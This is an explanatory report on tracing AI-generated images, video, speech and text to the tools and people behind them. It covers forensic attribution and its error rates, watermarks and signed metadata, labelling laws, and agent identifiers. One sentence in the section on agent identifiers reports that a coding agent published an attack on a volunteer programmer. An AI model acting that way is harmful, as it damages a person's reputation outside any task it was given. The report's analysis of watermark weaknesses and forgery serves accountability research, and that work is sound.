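Many image generators produce a compressed version of a picture, then expand it into pixels with a component called a decoder, which leaves slight traces that differ between generators. In *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for these traces by compressing the suspect image with the suspected generator's own encoder and rebuilding it with the matching decoder. They then repeat both steps on the result.

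Each rebuild changes the image slightly. The researchers separate the changes by colour and into 16 bands, from broad shapes to fine detail. If *E*₁ is the strength of the changes in one band after the first rebuild, and *E*₂ is their strength after the second, they calculate

log *E*₁ − log *E*₂.

A positive number means the second rebuild changed that band less than the first did. Three colours and 16 bands give 48 numbers, which the analyst compares with those for images known to come from the generator. Comparing the two rebuilds makes the result less sensitive to reposting. For example, if a social network's compression doubles both *E*₁ and *E*₂ in a band, the number for that band stays the same.

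This method needs only about 100 sample images per generator, but it also needs the generator's encoder and decoder. Anyone can download these for an open-weight model, and all seven generators in the test were open-weight. For a closed commercial product, normally only the company could run the analysis.

Analysts who cannot get a generator's components can train a classifier on labelled examples of its output. In *Face-trace*, Infantino, Schiavella and Amerini (2026) did this with 5,000 synthetic faces from ten generators, including Midjourney and DALL-E 3. A general-purpose vision model turned each face into a list of 1,280 numbers, and a small network learned which patterns went with which generator.

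Video provides more evidence than still images because generators also differ in how they handle motion. Kundu and colleagues' network examines each frame and then looks for inconsistencies between frames. They tested it on 19 generators. After learning to separate real videos from fake ones, it reached 95.0% accuracy with 0.5% of the labelled videos, compared with 97.4% for a network trained on all of them. Labels still seem to matter, since *Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* (2026) reports only 20.5% accuracy for a method that uses no training, although on a different set of videos. Video compression is a particular problem because it can destroy traces both within and between frames.

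Researchers call identifying the generator behind cloned speech *source tracing*. Speech generators commonly produce the final sound wave with a component called a vocoder, which tends to leave traces at high frequencies. Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro (2026), in *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks*, trained a network on about 700 English clips from each generator. The network compares parts of a new clip with stored examples from the known generators. For 38 of 44 generator families, the most useful evidence was above 3,000 hertz.

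The AI tool behind a voice-clone scam is harder to identify from a phone recording, because a traditional phone line carries little sound above about 3,400 hertz. It is still possible, and Pindrop did so when it matched the fake Biden robocall to ElevenLabs.

In text, the choice of words is the only thing to analyse. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, made five versions of one language model, each adjusted to predict texts from one family of models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama or Mistral). For a new text, each version calculates the probability of every word, or part of a word, given the words before it. They attribute the text to the family whose version gives the highest probabilities overall, and limit the influence of any single word so that a few unusual ones can't decide the result. They used about 30,000 texts per family, each roughly 90 to 220 words long.

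### Known tools and new ones

Most researchers test attribution on a *closed set*, where the true generator is always one of the candidates and the software must choose one of them. In an *open-set* test, the file may come from a generator that the analysts have never sampled, and the software should then reject every candidate. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025) points out that researchers often conflate the two. Someone investigating a scam usually faces the open-set problem, because the scammer's tool may not be among the candidates.

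The table shows how much accuracy falls when the test becomes more realistic.

| Study | Material | Closed-set accuracy | Result of a harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Images from 7 generators | 99.8% | 87.2% accuracy after sharing on Telegram, WeChat or Facebook |
| Infantino and colleagues | Faces from 10 known and 10 unknown generators | 96.7% | Rejected 48% of images from unknown generators |
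| Negroni and colleagues (2026) | Speech from 44 known and 11 unknown families | 99.7% | Rejected 69% of clips from unknown families |
| Ko and colleagues | Text from 5 families | 99.7% | 84.3% accuracy on newer versions of the same models |

Infantino and colleagues' software wrongly attributed 52% of images from unknown generators to one of the ten known generators instead of rejecting them. It might have done worse in a test with only recent generators, because three of the ten unknown ones were versions of StyleGAN. StyleGAN belongs to an older type of generator, which *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) describes as generally less challenging than modern ones.

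Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring the Unknown*, got much better results with speech. They used a dataset of 140 generators in 51 languages and merged different versions of the same system. With the software set to catch 95% of clips from unknown systems, it wrongly rejected only 2% of clips from known ones. However, they chose that setting using ten systems the software had not been trained on, then tested it on ten others. They left recordings from real-world conditions to future work. An investigator is more likely to be in the position of Negroni and colleagues, who chose their setting using only known generators and tested it on systems recently added to the dataset.

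Forensic software can become less accurate when a company releases new versions of its models. Ko and colleagues trained their software on the oldest of four versions of each model family, and its accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on the three newer ones. When the subject matter and writing instructions were also unfamiliar, accuracy fell to 74.3%. That is well above the 20% expected from guessing at random among five families, but about one attribution in four would still be wrong.

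One way to keep up is to compare a file directly with samples from a suspected tool. Negroni, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Source Verification for Speech Deepfakes*, using five reference clips from each generator, none of which the software had encountered in training. The error rate, measured at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common, was 4.8% on clean recordings and 15.0% after ordinary MP3 compression. On an older dataset, which also included voices converted from real recordings, compression raised it from 25.5% to 39.7%. An investigator who already suspects a particular voice generator could use this method without retraining the software, but a match would mean little if the recording had been through a messaging app.

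Repeated edits make an image harder to trace than a single upload does. Wang and colleagues measured how often an image from the suspected generator scored higher than one from another generator. The rate was 98% after one edit, 86% after two and 64% after three, where 50% is chance. A fake that has passed through several group chats may therefore be much harder to trace than the 87.2% for one upload suggests.

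Analysts can sometimes link files from the same unknown tool without naming it. Infantino and colleagues sorted images from the ten unknown generators into groups, and 89% of the grouped images were in a group dominated by images from their own generator. That share fell to 47% after one edit and 29% after three. An incident database could use such groups to record that two scams apparently involved the same unidentified tool, but at present this would work only with files close to the original.

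### How many accusations are right?

Closed-set accuracy measures how often the software correctly identifies the source of a file when researchers already know that source. An investigator needs to know how likely it is that firm X's tool made a file the software attributes to X. That likelihood depends on what share of the files come from X.

Suppose that a classifier attributes 95% of X's images to X, but also 2% of everyone else's, and that X's tool made 5% of all images. Out of 100 images, X made 5, and the classifier attributes 4.75 of them to X on average. It also attributes 1.9 of the other 95 to X. So 4.75 of every 6.65 accusations against X are right, or about 71%. In general, if X made a share *s* of the images, the classifier attributes a share *h* of X's images to X, and it wrongly attributes a share *f* of the others to X, the proportion of correct accusations is

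*sh* ÷ (*sh* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

The same classifier gives very different results for large and small developers.

| X's true share of images | Share attributed to X | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 98% |
| 5% | 6.65% | 71% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 19% |

If X made only 0.5% of the images, four out of five accusations against it would be false, and it would appear responsible for five times its true share. Such errors would inflate the totals of small developers, whereas missing names tend to inflate those of large ones.

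Wang and colleagues found the same effect with their own software. They measured average precision, which is roughly the proportion of accusations that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser settings. For images shared on social networks, the software's average precision fell from 88% when the suspected generator had made one image in eight to 64% when it had made one in 128. The best earlier method they tested fell from 56% to 15%.

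Nobody knows each tool's share of real incidents, but other evidence in a case can narrow the possibilities. If police find two image apps on a suspect's phone, one of them X, and either is equally likely to have made the picture, the probability that X made it is 50% before the forensic test, instead of 5%. A match to X would then be right 98% of the time, assuming the 2% error rate applies to the other app.

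Testing several files from one incident can also help. If the classifier's errors were independent, two matches would raise the chance that X was responsible from 71% to 99%. But errors are often not independent. A classifier that confuses one tool with another may do so every time, in which case a hundred matching files from the same source could be no stronger evidence than one.

Wrong accusations are less of a problem for someone who only wants to know X's share of the total. An analyst who knows the two error rates can subtract the expected mistakes:

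(0.0665 − 0.02) ÷ (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.05.

This correction recovers X's true share of 5%, although 29% of the individual accusations are false. Forensic analysis might therefore be better at measuring accountability bias across a large sample of unattributed incidents than at identifying the tool in any one of them. But the analyst would have to measure the error rates on similar material. If reposting raised the false-match rate from 2% to 4% and nobody noticed, the same correction would put X's share at 7%.

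### Copies and shared parts

Developers often build new tools from existing ones. Anyone can *fine-tune* an open-weight model (train it further to change what it does) and release the result under another name. The new model may leave nearly the same traces as the original. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably distinguish between generators that use the same encoder and decoder.

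If a nudify app ran on a fine-tuned copy of a well-known image model, forensic analysis might identify the original model but miss the company that adapted it to undress people. An editor who entered only the original model's maker would blame a company that may have had nothing to do with the app. Under the AIID's definition, both companies could be developers, since one built the underlying technology and the other supplied the product.

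Speech generators also share parts. Negroni and colleagues' 2026 test included Veena, a generator new to their software. The software rejected only 2.4% of Veena's clips, and its best match for 99.7% of the clips was a version of another generator, Orpheus. Veena and Orpheus are built on the same Llama language model. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the clips came from something closely related to Orpheus.

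Text analysis can point to a company whose model is not part of the tool. Developers sometimes train a new model on the output of a stronger one, a practice called *distillation*. Ko and colleagues tested six models whose developers had disclosed the source of the training text, and their software attributed most of each model's output to that source. Two of the six, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, had been trained on GPT output. The software attributed most of their text to GPT, although OpenAI had not released either of them.

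Investigators can avoid some of these mistakes by giving a less specific answer. Negroni and colleagues reached 88% accuracy when identifying the exact speech generator and 99.7% when identifying its family. Kundu and colleagues attribute videos at several levels, including the underlying model, the development team and the exact generator. An editor filling in a database's developer field may need only the team. But even a confident match to a family doesn't identify the developer if the family includes generators from several companies.

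### Which tools get blamed by mistake

Attribution software can name only the tools its makers included, which biases its results toward those tools. Suppose an analyst ran Infantino and colleagues' software on 1,000 images, half from the ten known generators and half from the ten unknown ones. At the rates they measured, it would attribute about 473 of the first 500 images and 260 of the second 500 to known generators. Known generators would receive all 733 attributions despite having made only half of the images, and at least 260 of those attributions, or 35%, would be false.

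Ko and colleagues' results suggest that this could hurt the most famous companies. In a separate experiment, they gave their software only GPT, Claude and Gemini as candidates and tested it on models from other developers. It attributed 85% of the texts from Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, to Claude, and 91% of those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. It could also answer "none of the three", but did so for at most 0.4% of the texts from any of the seven models in this group, which included Kimi and DeepSeek. The researchers wanted to learn which models resemble each other and do not assume that these developers used distillation. But if an investigator used the software this way on a scam message written with Kimi, the result would probably implicate Anthropic.

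Wrong attributions do not always point to famous firms, though. When Negroni and colleagues' 2026 software was given speech from an unknown generator, its most common answers included Llasa and Spark-TTS, which few people outside the field have heard of. These tools were among the possible answers because researchers had samples of them.

Researchers often have fewer samples from closed commercial products. *Representation and Reference Selection in Training-Free Synthetic Image Attribution* (2026) lists this shortage as one obstacle to training classifiers. Researchers may have little material even from a well-known product. All of Kundu and colleagues' results for OpenAI's video generator Sora are multiples of one fifteenth, so they may have tested only 15 Sora videos. The two most accurate versions of the software recognised Sora only 60% to 73% of the time, far below the overall average,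 but so small a test would not establish how recognisable Sora is.

Forensic analysis could offset part of the bias towards companies that keep records, because analysts can test images against an open-weight model without its maker's help. If investigators used such methods routinely, identification rates might rise more for open-weight image models than for closed ones. The effect could be the reverse for text, as the Kimi example suggests.

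Negroni and colleagues trained their 2026 software only on English, and its accuracy fell to about 60% on 38 other languages. Much of the drop came from a few generators for which the training data included only one speaker's voice. With those generators excluded, accuracy was 89% across the remaining 34 languages, but only 56% in Russian. Analysts who relied on such software would misidentify a tool's supplier more often when the people targeted don't speak English.

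### How much proof is enough?

The proof required to name a company should depend on how much a wrong match would harm it. Even a database entry marked "alleged" can count against a company. The AIID already bans editors from guessing the developer from the style of the output, and an editor who entered the result of attribution software would be making the same kind of guess, even if the software were more accurate than the editor's own judgment.

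Others can check a finding that a forensic laboratory has published, so an editor could put it in a note, along with the list of candidates, the error rate on similar files and whether the software could return "none of these". Leaving the identified company out of the developer field would be safer until other evidence supported the match. In the Biden robocall case, ElevenLabs reportedly suspended the account responsible, which supported the match.

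A regulator needs less certainty to ask a question than to impose a fine. If the match to X has a 71% chance of being right, a letter asking X to search its records is reasonable, and even 19% might be enough if the harm is serious. X could then confirm or rule out its involvement if it keeps suitable records. If X's model is open-weight, the regulator would have to look for other evidence, such as files on a suspect's computer. A fine would require much more evidence than the original match.

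Courts set the highest standard. In an American or English civil case, the person suing usually has to show that a disputed fact is more likely true than not. A 71% chance appears to meet that test, but it depends on the assumption that X made 5% of all images, which X's lawyers could challenge. If the true figure were 0.5%, the chance would be 19%. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which a single match of this quality could not provide.

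An expert witness must also be able to explain the result. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) argues that a deepfake presented as evidence requires an explanation of why the audio is fake, which a neural network's internal numbers cannot provide. Naming the generator raises the same difficulty. Partly for this reason, Negroni and colleagues designed their 2026 software so that an analyst can play the stored example that a suspect clip most resembles. But the software locates the resemblance only within broad ranges of pitch, and a resemblance to one generator does not rule out another that nobody has tested.

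American federal judges can consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. An error rate measured on clean laboratory recordings would be misleading if the recording in court came from a phone call. The expert would need to test the method on recordings sent through the same kind of phone network, including some from generators outside the candidate list.

Even a conclusive match would identify only the tool that made the file. Millions of people may use the same voice generator, and the traces it leaves in a recording do not depend on who typed the words. To find the user, investigators would need other evidence, such as customer records or a seized computer.

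## Can marks added at creation identify the AI tool?

A mark can identify the AI tool if the developer added one, the mark survived, and someone can read it. Large AI companies now mark much of what their tools produce, while many small apps and open-weight models add no marks. Marks therefore make the best-known tools even easier to name, which can increase accountability bias. They can also help a company show that its tool did not make a file.

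A *provenance mark* is a watermark, signed metadata or label that a tool attaches to content on creating it.

### The picture of Trump with a walker

On 11 December 2025, Keith Edwards, a Democratic political strategist, posted a picture on X that seemed to show President Trump using a walker. It received millions of views. Fact-checkers gave the picture to Google's chatbot Gemini, which can look for SynthID, an invisible watermark in images from Google's AI tools. Gemini found the watermark and responded that "most or all of this image was edited or generated with Google AI", according to Snopes' *Don't fall for photo showing Trump using walker* (2025). Duke (2025), in *Fact Check*, got much the same answer, apparently on the evening of the post.

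The AI Incident Database's *Reported Viral AI-Generated Photo Purportedly Shows Donald Trump Using a Walker* lists Google as the developer. It lists the deployers as Edwards and "Unknown actors", because nobody knows whether Edwards made the picture or only posted it. He had not replied when Snopes published its article. The incident is therefore attributed, but the person who used the tool may still be unidentified. Editors also listed SynthID as an implicated system, although its only known role was to help expose the fake.

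The words "edited or generated" matter because the picture could have carried the same watermark if somebody had made it with another company's tool and then retouched it with Google's. An editor who entered only Google in the incident record would then have left out the company whose tool made most of the picture.

Some marks are visible. Indicator reported in May 2026 that a Lyft driver in Florida had charged two teenagers a damage fee and submitted a photo of spilled food as proof. One of the teenagers noticed the Gemini logo in the corner of the photo. Lyft already knew who the driver was, so both the tool and its user could be identified in that case.

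### How a watermark works

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, and often has several acceptable choices. In SynthID's text version, the model draws a few candidates, and a secret key combined with the preceding words gives each one a random-looking number. The candidates then enter a knockout tournament in which the higher number wins. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that anyone with the key can recalculate the numbers for a finished text and average them. A high average suggests that the model wrote the text.

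Suppose, to simplify, that each candidate's number is 0 or 1 with equal probability and that two candidates compete for each word. In unmarked text, about half the words will have a 1. In marked text, a word has a 0 only if both candidates did, so about three quarters will have a 1. If *G* of the *n* words have a 1, the text differs from chance by

(*G* − *n*/2) ÷ (√*n*/2)

standard deviations. A marked text of 200 words would typically have 150 ones, which is 7.1 standard deviations above chance and practically impossible by luck. A marked message of 20 words would typically have 15, and about 2% of unmarked messages would do as well. Investigators would therefore need to combine many short WhatsApp messages from a scammer before the watermark could tell them much.

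The watermark is also weak in text where few words have a real alternative, such as computer code. If only one word in five had an alternative, a marked text of 200 words would have about 110 ones, and 9% of unmarked texts would have at least that many. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID's text watermark on two open-weight models and found that detecting it in code was little better than guessing.

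Google marks pictures differently, using two neural networks. The encoder slightly changes the pixels of a finished image, and the decoder is trained to recognise those changes. According to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), the decoder detects whether the watermark is present and reads a hidden string of ones and zeros (bits) called the *payload*. In the version available to Google's partners, the payload is 136 bits long, which is more than enough to give every model, customer or user a different number.

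### How signed metadata works

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for signing metadata. A tool that follows the standard attaches a statement to each file. According to OpenAI, the statement can include which service created the file, when, and details of the file's history. The tool also calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs the statement and the code with a secret key. Software with the matching public key can check who signed the statement and whether anyone has changed the file since.

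Signed metadata can hold more detail than a watermark, but it is more easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that metadata may not survive an upload or a change of file format. OpenAI has attached C2PA metadata to images since 2024 and began adding SynthID to them too in May 2026. It extended SynthID to audio in July, and in October it announced similar work on text in the EU.

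### Who can read each mark

| Mark | What it can identify | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible logo | The product | Anyone |
| SynthID in images | The company and, through the payload, the model, customer or user | Anyone can check for the watermark with a public detector; the payload may need the company's help |
| SynthID in text | The holder of the key, or one customer if each has a separate key | Whoever has the key, or access to a detector that uses it |
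| C2PA metadata | The service, the time and the editing history | Anyone with free software |

In 2025, only trusted testers could use Google's dedicated detector, although anyone could ask Gemini about an image. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a public version on 7 October 2026 that also covers tools from Google's partners. Those partners include OpenAI, ElevenLabs, NVIDIA, Kakao and Apple (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Detection for Apple's models was still to come in October (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*).

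Several companies now use SynthID, so finding its watermark in an image no longer proves that Google's tool made the image. The detector must also identify which company's version it is. Gowal and colleagues recommend using the payload, the data encoded in the watermark, for this when many customers share one watermarking service. OpenAI's checker looks only for marks from OpenAI's tools, so a positive result is enough to identify the company.

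Outsiders have less access to text watermarks. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark its text, and promised a public way to check for the mark. The company says the watermark contains nothing that identifies a person, organisation or conversation, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot confirm this. If Anthropic gave each customer a different key, it could identify the customer behind a text by finding the matching key, and the text would look no different. Nemecek and colleagues do not allege that Anthropic does this.

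### Does the law require a name?

A law can require a mark without requiring it to identify the tool.

| Rule | In force since | Who must add the mark | Required content besides AI origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Providers of generative AI services | The provider's name or code, and a number for the item |
| India's amended IT rules | 20 February 2026 | Online services that let people create or alter content with AI | A unique identifier for the service, where technically feasible |
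| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Providers of generative AI systems | None |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Providers with more than 1 million monthly users | The provider, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier, where feasible |

China requires the hidden label in a file's metadata to identify the provider, though a code is enough. A victim might not recognise the code, but officials could presumably look it up. China also places duties on platforms and users, while India focuses mainly on the online services that carry content, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026).

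California's rules on marks cover images, video and audio, but not text. The state also requires each provider to offer a free public detector, which must not reveal personal information it finds in a file. A victim could therefore learn which system made a fake but not who used it.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires only a mark that lets software detect that the content is artificial. In practice, a mark can still identify the provider, because a company's detector generally recognises the marks of its own tools. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026, and Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Under the code, providers should use at least two kinds of mark, mainly metadata and invisible watermarks, and offer free public detectors. According to Indicator,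 about 190 organisations had signed the code by August, but only 82 had signed the section that commits providers to building a detector. Other providers had until 2 December to make their content detectable in some way.

The EU's marking duty applies to finished systems, such as apps and websites, not to the models inside them. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) explain in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that a company releasing only a model does not have to mark anything, but whoever builds an app on it does, even if the app is free and open-source. So someone who runs an open-weight model at home may produce unmarked images without any company having broken Article 50. California plans to narrow this gap from January 2027 by barring websites from knowingly offering downloads of AI systems that do not add the required marks.

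### How many tools add marks?

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators before the European and Californian rules applied. They generated at least two images with each, searched the files for marks and read the companies' documentation. They found that 19 of the 50 generators (38%) added a machine-readable mark, though some of these marked only some of their images.

| Type of tool | Tested | With a mark |
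|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own models, such as OpenAI and Google | 10 | 8 |
| Apps that disclose whose model they use | 15 | 6 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Apps that use other companies' models under their own brand | 15 | 3 |

The researchers tried five heavily downloaded open-weight models through Hugging Face's built-in image tool, and none produced a mark. Eight of the ten companies with their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40 tools. If each of the 50 tools had caused one incident, and marks were the only way to identify a tool, the ten companies would have accounted for 42% of the identified incidents but only 20% of all incidents. Real tools do not cause equal numbers of incidents, and a few large services may produce most of the images.

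Not every mark identifies the app, either. Six of the 19 tools had a watermark from an open-source library used with models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. This watermark might help trace the underlying model but would not identify the company that sold the app. OpenAI's newer marks have the same limitation. OpenAI also adds them to images that other companies' apps request from its models, which makes those images easier to trace, but the marks identify OpenAI rather than the company behind the app.

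In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 large providers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Midjourney and ElevenLabs. Seven did not seem to have one, although the new laws appeared to require it. Only one of the six detectors they found recognised every test image from its own company's tool. The researchers chose providers with enough traffic to fall under California's law, so the test covered companies that are already easy to name and could not show how often obscure apps mark their output.

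### Do platforms keep and show the marks?

Most people see fakes on social networks, where a mark helps only if the platform preserves it or displays a label. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools.

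Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of Indicator's posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The journalists used only well-known tools, so the results provide little evidence about fakes from tools that add no mark.

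Some failures happened because companies use different formats. Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC, an organisation that sets technical standards for news media. Meta AI had used one of IPTC's metadata tags instead of C2PA's signed metadata. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI. Someone looking for the source of a fake on those three sites would have had more help if it came from OpenAI than from Meta.

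YouTube has since made its labels more prominent and begun adding them automatically when it detects significant use of realistic AI content. Gutelle (2026) reports that uploaders cannot remove a label if C2PA metadata shows AI use or if the video came from Google's own tools. But incident database editors cannot fill in the developer field from a label that reads only "AI-generated". The platform would have to show the name in the metadata or keep the file's marks intact for someone else to check.

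### How reliable is a match?

Gowal and colleagues tested the version of SynthID that Google offers its partners on 10,000 photographs, altered in 30 everyday ways such as cropping and compression. They set the detector to flag 0.1% of unmarked images by mistake, on average, under the most severe alterations. It found 99.98% of marked images on average, and 98.06% after the hardest combinations of alterations. The best of the other methods they tested found 90.62% on average. Google was measuring its own product, but these rates are much higher than most forensic software achieves on files from social networks.

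The low false-alarm rate matters even more when a company made only a small share of the images. If X's tool made 5% of them, 98% of matches to X would be right at SynthID's rates, compared with 71% for the forensic classifier in the earlier invented example. If X's tool made 0.5%, the figures would be 83% and 19%.

Reading the payload is harder than detecting the watermark. After the hardest combinations of changes, the decoder read 89.46% of the bits correctly, or about 14 mistakes in 136. If the mistakes were independent, the decoder would almost never read the whole string correctly. A developer can compensate by storing a shorter number several times. For example, 135 bits could hold five copies of a 27-bit number, which has 134 million possible values. If the decoder took a majority vote on each bit, it would recover the whole number about 76% of the time. A damaged image might still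 reveal which company's tool made it, but not which model or customer.

Even a very reliable detector can implicate an innocent company. Gowal and colleagues consider attackers who forge a watermark on incriminating content to blame someone else. A company could defend itself by storing a compact description of each image it generates. If a marked image matches none of these descriptions, the mark may be forged. But storing every description indefinitely would be expensive, and outsiders would have to trust the company's account of its own records.

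A genuine mark can mislead too. According to Nemecek and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that text written by a person and edited by Claude also carries Claude's watermark. If a scammer wrote a message and asked Claude to correct the spelling, a match would show that Claude had processed the text, but not that it had devised the scam. An incident database could avoid some of this confusion by recording the mark found, who checked for it and the exact result, as Snopes did with the Trump picture.

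### Do marks reduce accountability bias?

In the earlier invented example, investigators named firm A in 90% of its 200 incidents, but named the tools behind the other 800 only 30% of the time. If A added a perfect mark to everything it makes, investigators would name A in all 200 of its incidents, but the other tools would be as hard to identify as before.

| Who adds marks | Named as A | Named as another tool | Not named | A's share of named incidents |
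|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 180 | 240 | 580 | 43% |
| Only A | 200 | 240 | 560 | 45% |
| A and tools behind half of the other incidents | 200 | 520 | 280 | 28% |
| Every tool | 200 | 800 | 0 | 20% |

A's mark reduces the number of unnamed incidents by 20 but raises A's apparent share from 43% to 45%, when its true share is 20%. A company that voluntarily marks its output could therefore look worse than a competitor that does not.

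A's mark makes the simple ranking less accurate, but it could make a careful estimate much more accurate. If the mark is on every file A makes and always survives, an unmarked file cannot have come from A. A researcher who tested the files from all 560 unnamed incidents and found no mark could rule A out of every one. A's share of all the incidents would then be exactly 20%, with no need to guess who caused the rest.

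Marks can identify the tool only if the researcher has the files and knows how often the marks fail. Police in Westfield recovered no images to test, and the victim of a voice-clone scam may have no recording. OpenAI's checker reports no conclusion when it finds no mark, since a file may have lost one. That is sensible for a single file, but if the failure rate had been measured, a researcher could still estimate how many files in a large group came from OpenAI. According to Nemecek and colleagues, no company that uses a text watermark has published its detector's calibration. They recommend independent audits, which could supply the missing error rates.

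Wider adoption would also help. If the tools behind half of the other 800 incidents added perfect marks, A's share of the named incidents would fall to 28%. But the unmarked tools would account for only 17% of the named incidents, although they caused 40% of all incidents. A would stand out less, but companies that use marks would still look worse as a group than companies that don't.

Marks may also change which tools people choose. The Verfassungsblog article criticises the EU's code for paying too little attention to malicious users, who can turn to systems that add no marks. Suppose that half of the people misusing A switched to unmarked tools and caused the same harm there. A would then cause 100 incidents, and investigators could easily name it in all of them. They would name the tool in 270 of the other 900. That would leave 630 incidents unnamed, more than the 580 before A added its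 mark. A would account for 27% of the named incidents, still well above its new 10% share of all incidents.

Nobody has measured how many people would switch to tools without marks. The Trump picture shows that some widely shared fakes come from tools with marks, perhaps because the people making the fakes do not know about the marks or do not mind others learning which tool they used. A scammer who wants to stay hidden has more reason to avoid such tools.

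## Can an account or an AI agent be traced to a person?

Investigators can often trace an account to a person if a company ran the AI system and still has the records. If someone ran the model on their own computer, no AI company has records to search, so investigators must start from a website, phone line or bank account that the person used. Researchers and governments have proposed giving AI agents identifiers that lead back to an accountable person. In February 2026 a coding agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer. An identifier would probably have revealed the agent's operator only if websites had blocked agents without one.

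### From a file to a name

Suppose a scammer clones a voice with a commercial service and uses it to phone a victim. A watermark or forensic match might show which service generated the audio. That service may have records of the account that requested it, the user's payment card, and the network address they logged in from. The bank that issued the card, or the internet provider that assigned the address, may have the customer's name.

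| Record | Who has it | How long they keep it | What usually opens it in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | AI company | Often briefly; 30 days by default at Anthropic in 2025 | Search warrant |
| Account details and login addresses | AI company or social network | Varies by company | Subpoena |
| Calls made and received | Phone company | Varies | Subpoena |
| Card and bank payments | Bank | Five years for many records | Subpoena |
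| Who was using a network address | Internet provider | Varies, with no general legal minimum | Subpoena |
| Files on a computer or phone | The user | Until somebody deletes them | Search warrant |

A subpoena is a demand for records that prosecutors can often issue without asking a judge. A search warrant requires a judge to agree that the search will probably turn up evidence of a crime. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a subpoena is enough to get a customer's name, payment details and network addresses, but police generally need a warrant to read messages. Congress wrote the Act for phone and email companies, so it is less clear how far it covers conversations with an AI model. Police can also tell a company to preserve its records for 90 days while they apply for an order.

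AI companies may delete prompts before anyone knows there was a crime. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept prompts for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers arrange to have nothing stored. The retired man in Incident 1681 met the scammers in March 2025 and discovered his loss in June. If they had built the fake trading site in March with a service that deleted prompts after 30 days, the prompts would have been gone by June, unless the service had already flagged the account.

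Tracing a file to a name can also fail at several steps. If there are four steps and each independently works 80% of the time, investigators will reach a name in only 41% of cases. A second, independent route with the same odds, such as tracing the victim's money, would raise that to 65%.

Even a complete set of records may lead to the wrong person. A payment card may be stolen, and a network address may belong to a household, a café or a service that hides its customers' locations. AI companies could reduce this problem by checking customers' identities, as banks do when someone opens an account, although a scammer can pay somebody else to pass the check. In 2025, OpenAI began asking some organisations for government-issued ID before giving them access to its most advanced models through its developer interface.

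### A model on someone's own computer

When someone runs an open-weight model at home, the prompts stay on their machine. The website that supplied the model may have a list of downloads, but for a popular model the list would be too long to identify the user.

Investigators can still find the user when the output reaches other people. A scammer with a home-made voice clone needs a phone line and somewhere to receive money, and both leave records. A pupil who makes a fake nude at home and shows it to classmates on a phone may leave none. The pupil's phone or computer could then be the only evidence, and police need a suspect before they can search it.

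An agent that runs on a home computer can sometimes be traced, because it may send its requests over the internet to a commercial model. The model's provider then has a record of the account and, for a while, the prompts.

### What an agent identifier would contain

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an identifier to each *instance* of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. The identifier would have one part for the system and another for the instance. It would come with information such as the system's documentation, its past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created it or that it created. The company running the system would issue the identifier, and the agent would present it to any bank, phone company or website it dealt with.

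In one of their examples, an agent creates several others, possibly using different AI companies, to make scam calls. The phone company stores each caller's identifier with the call record. When victims complain, police take the identifiers to the AI companies, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could often do the same with network addresses, so the identifiers might only save time. However, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a network address may not reliably identify a single agent.

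An identifier is useful only if others can check it. Somebody could forge an identifier, alter it in transit, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Digital signatures can prevent forgery, and the same methods that tie signed metadata to a picture could tie an identifier to an agent's output. A name an agent gives itself proves very little. In an invented case in *How to Count AIs* (2026), an intruder appears in a network's logs as "Claude 6.1-Agent", but this name does not show that Anthropic sent the intruder or even that it ran on Claude.

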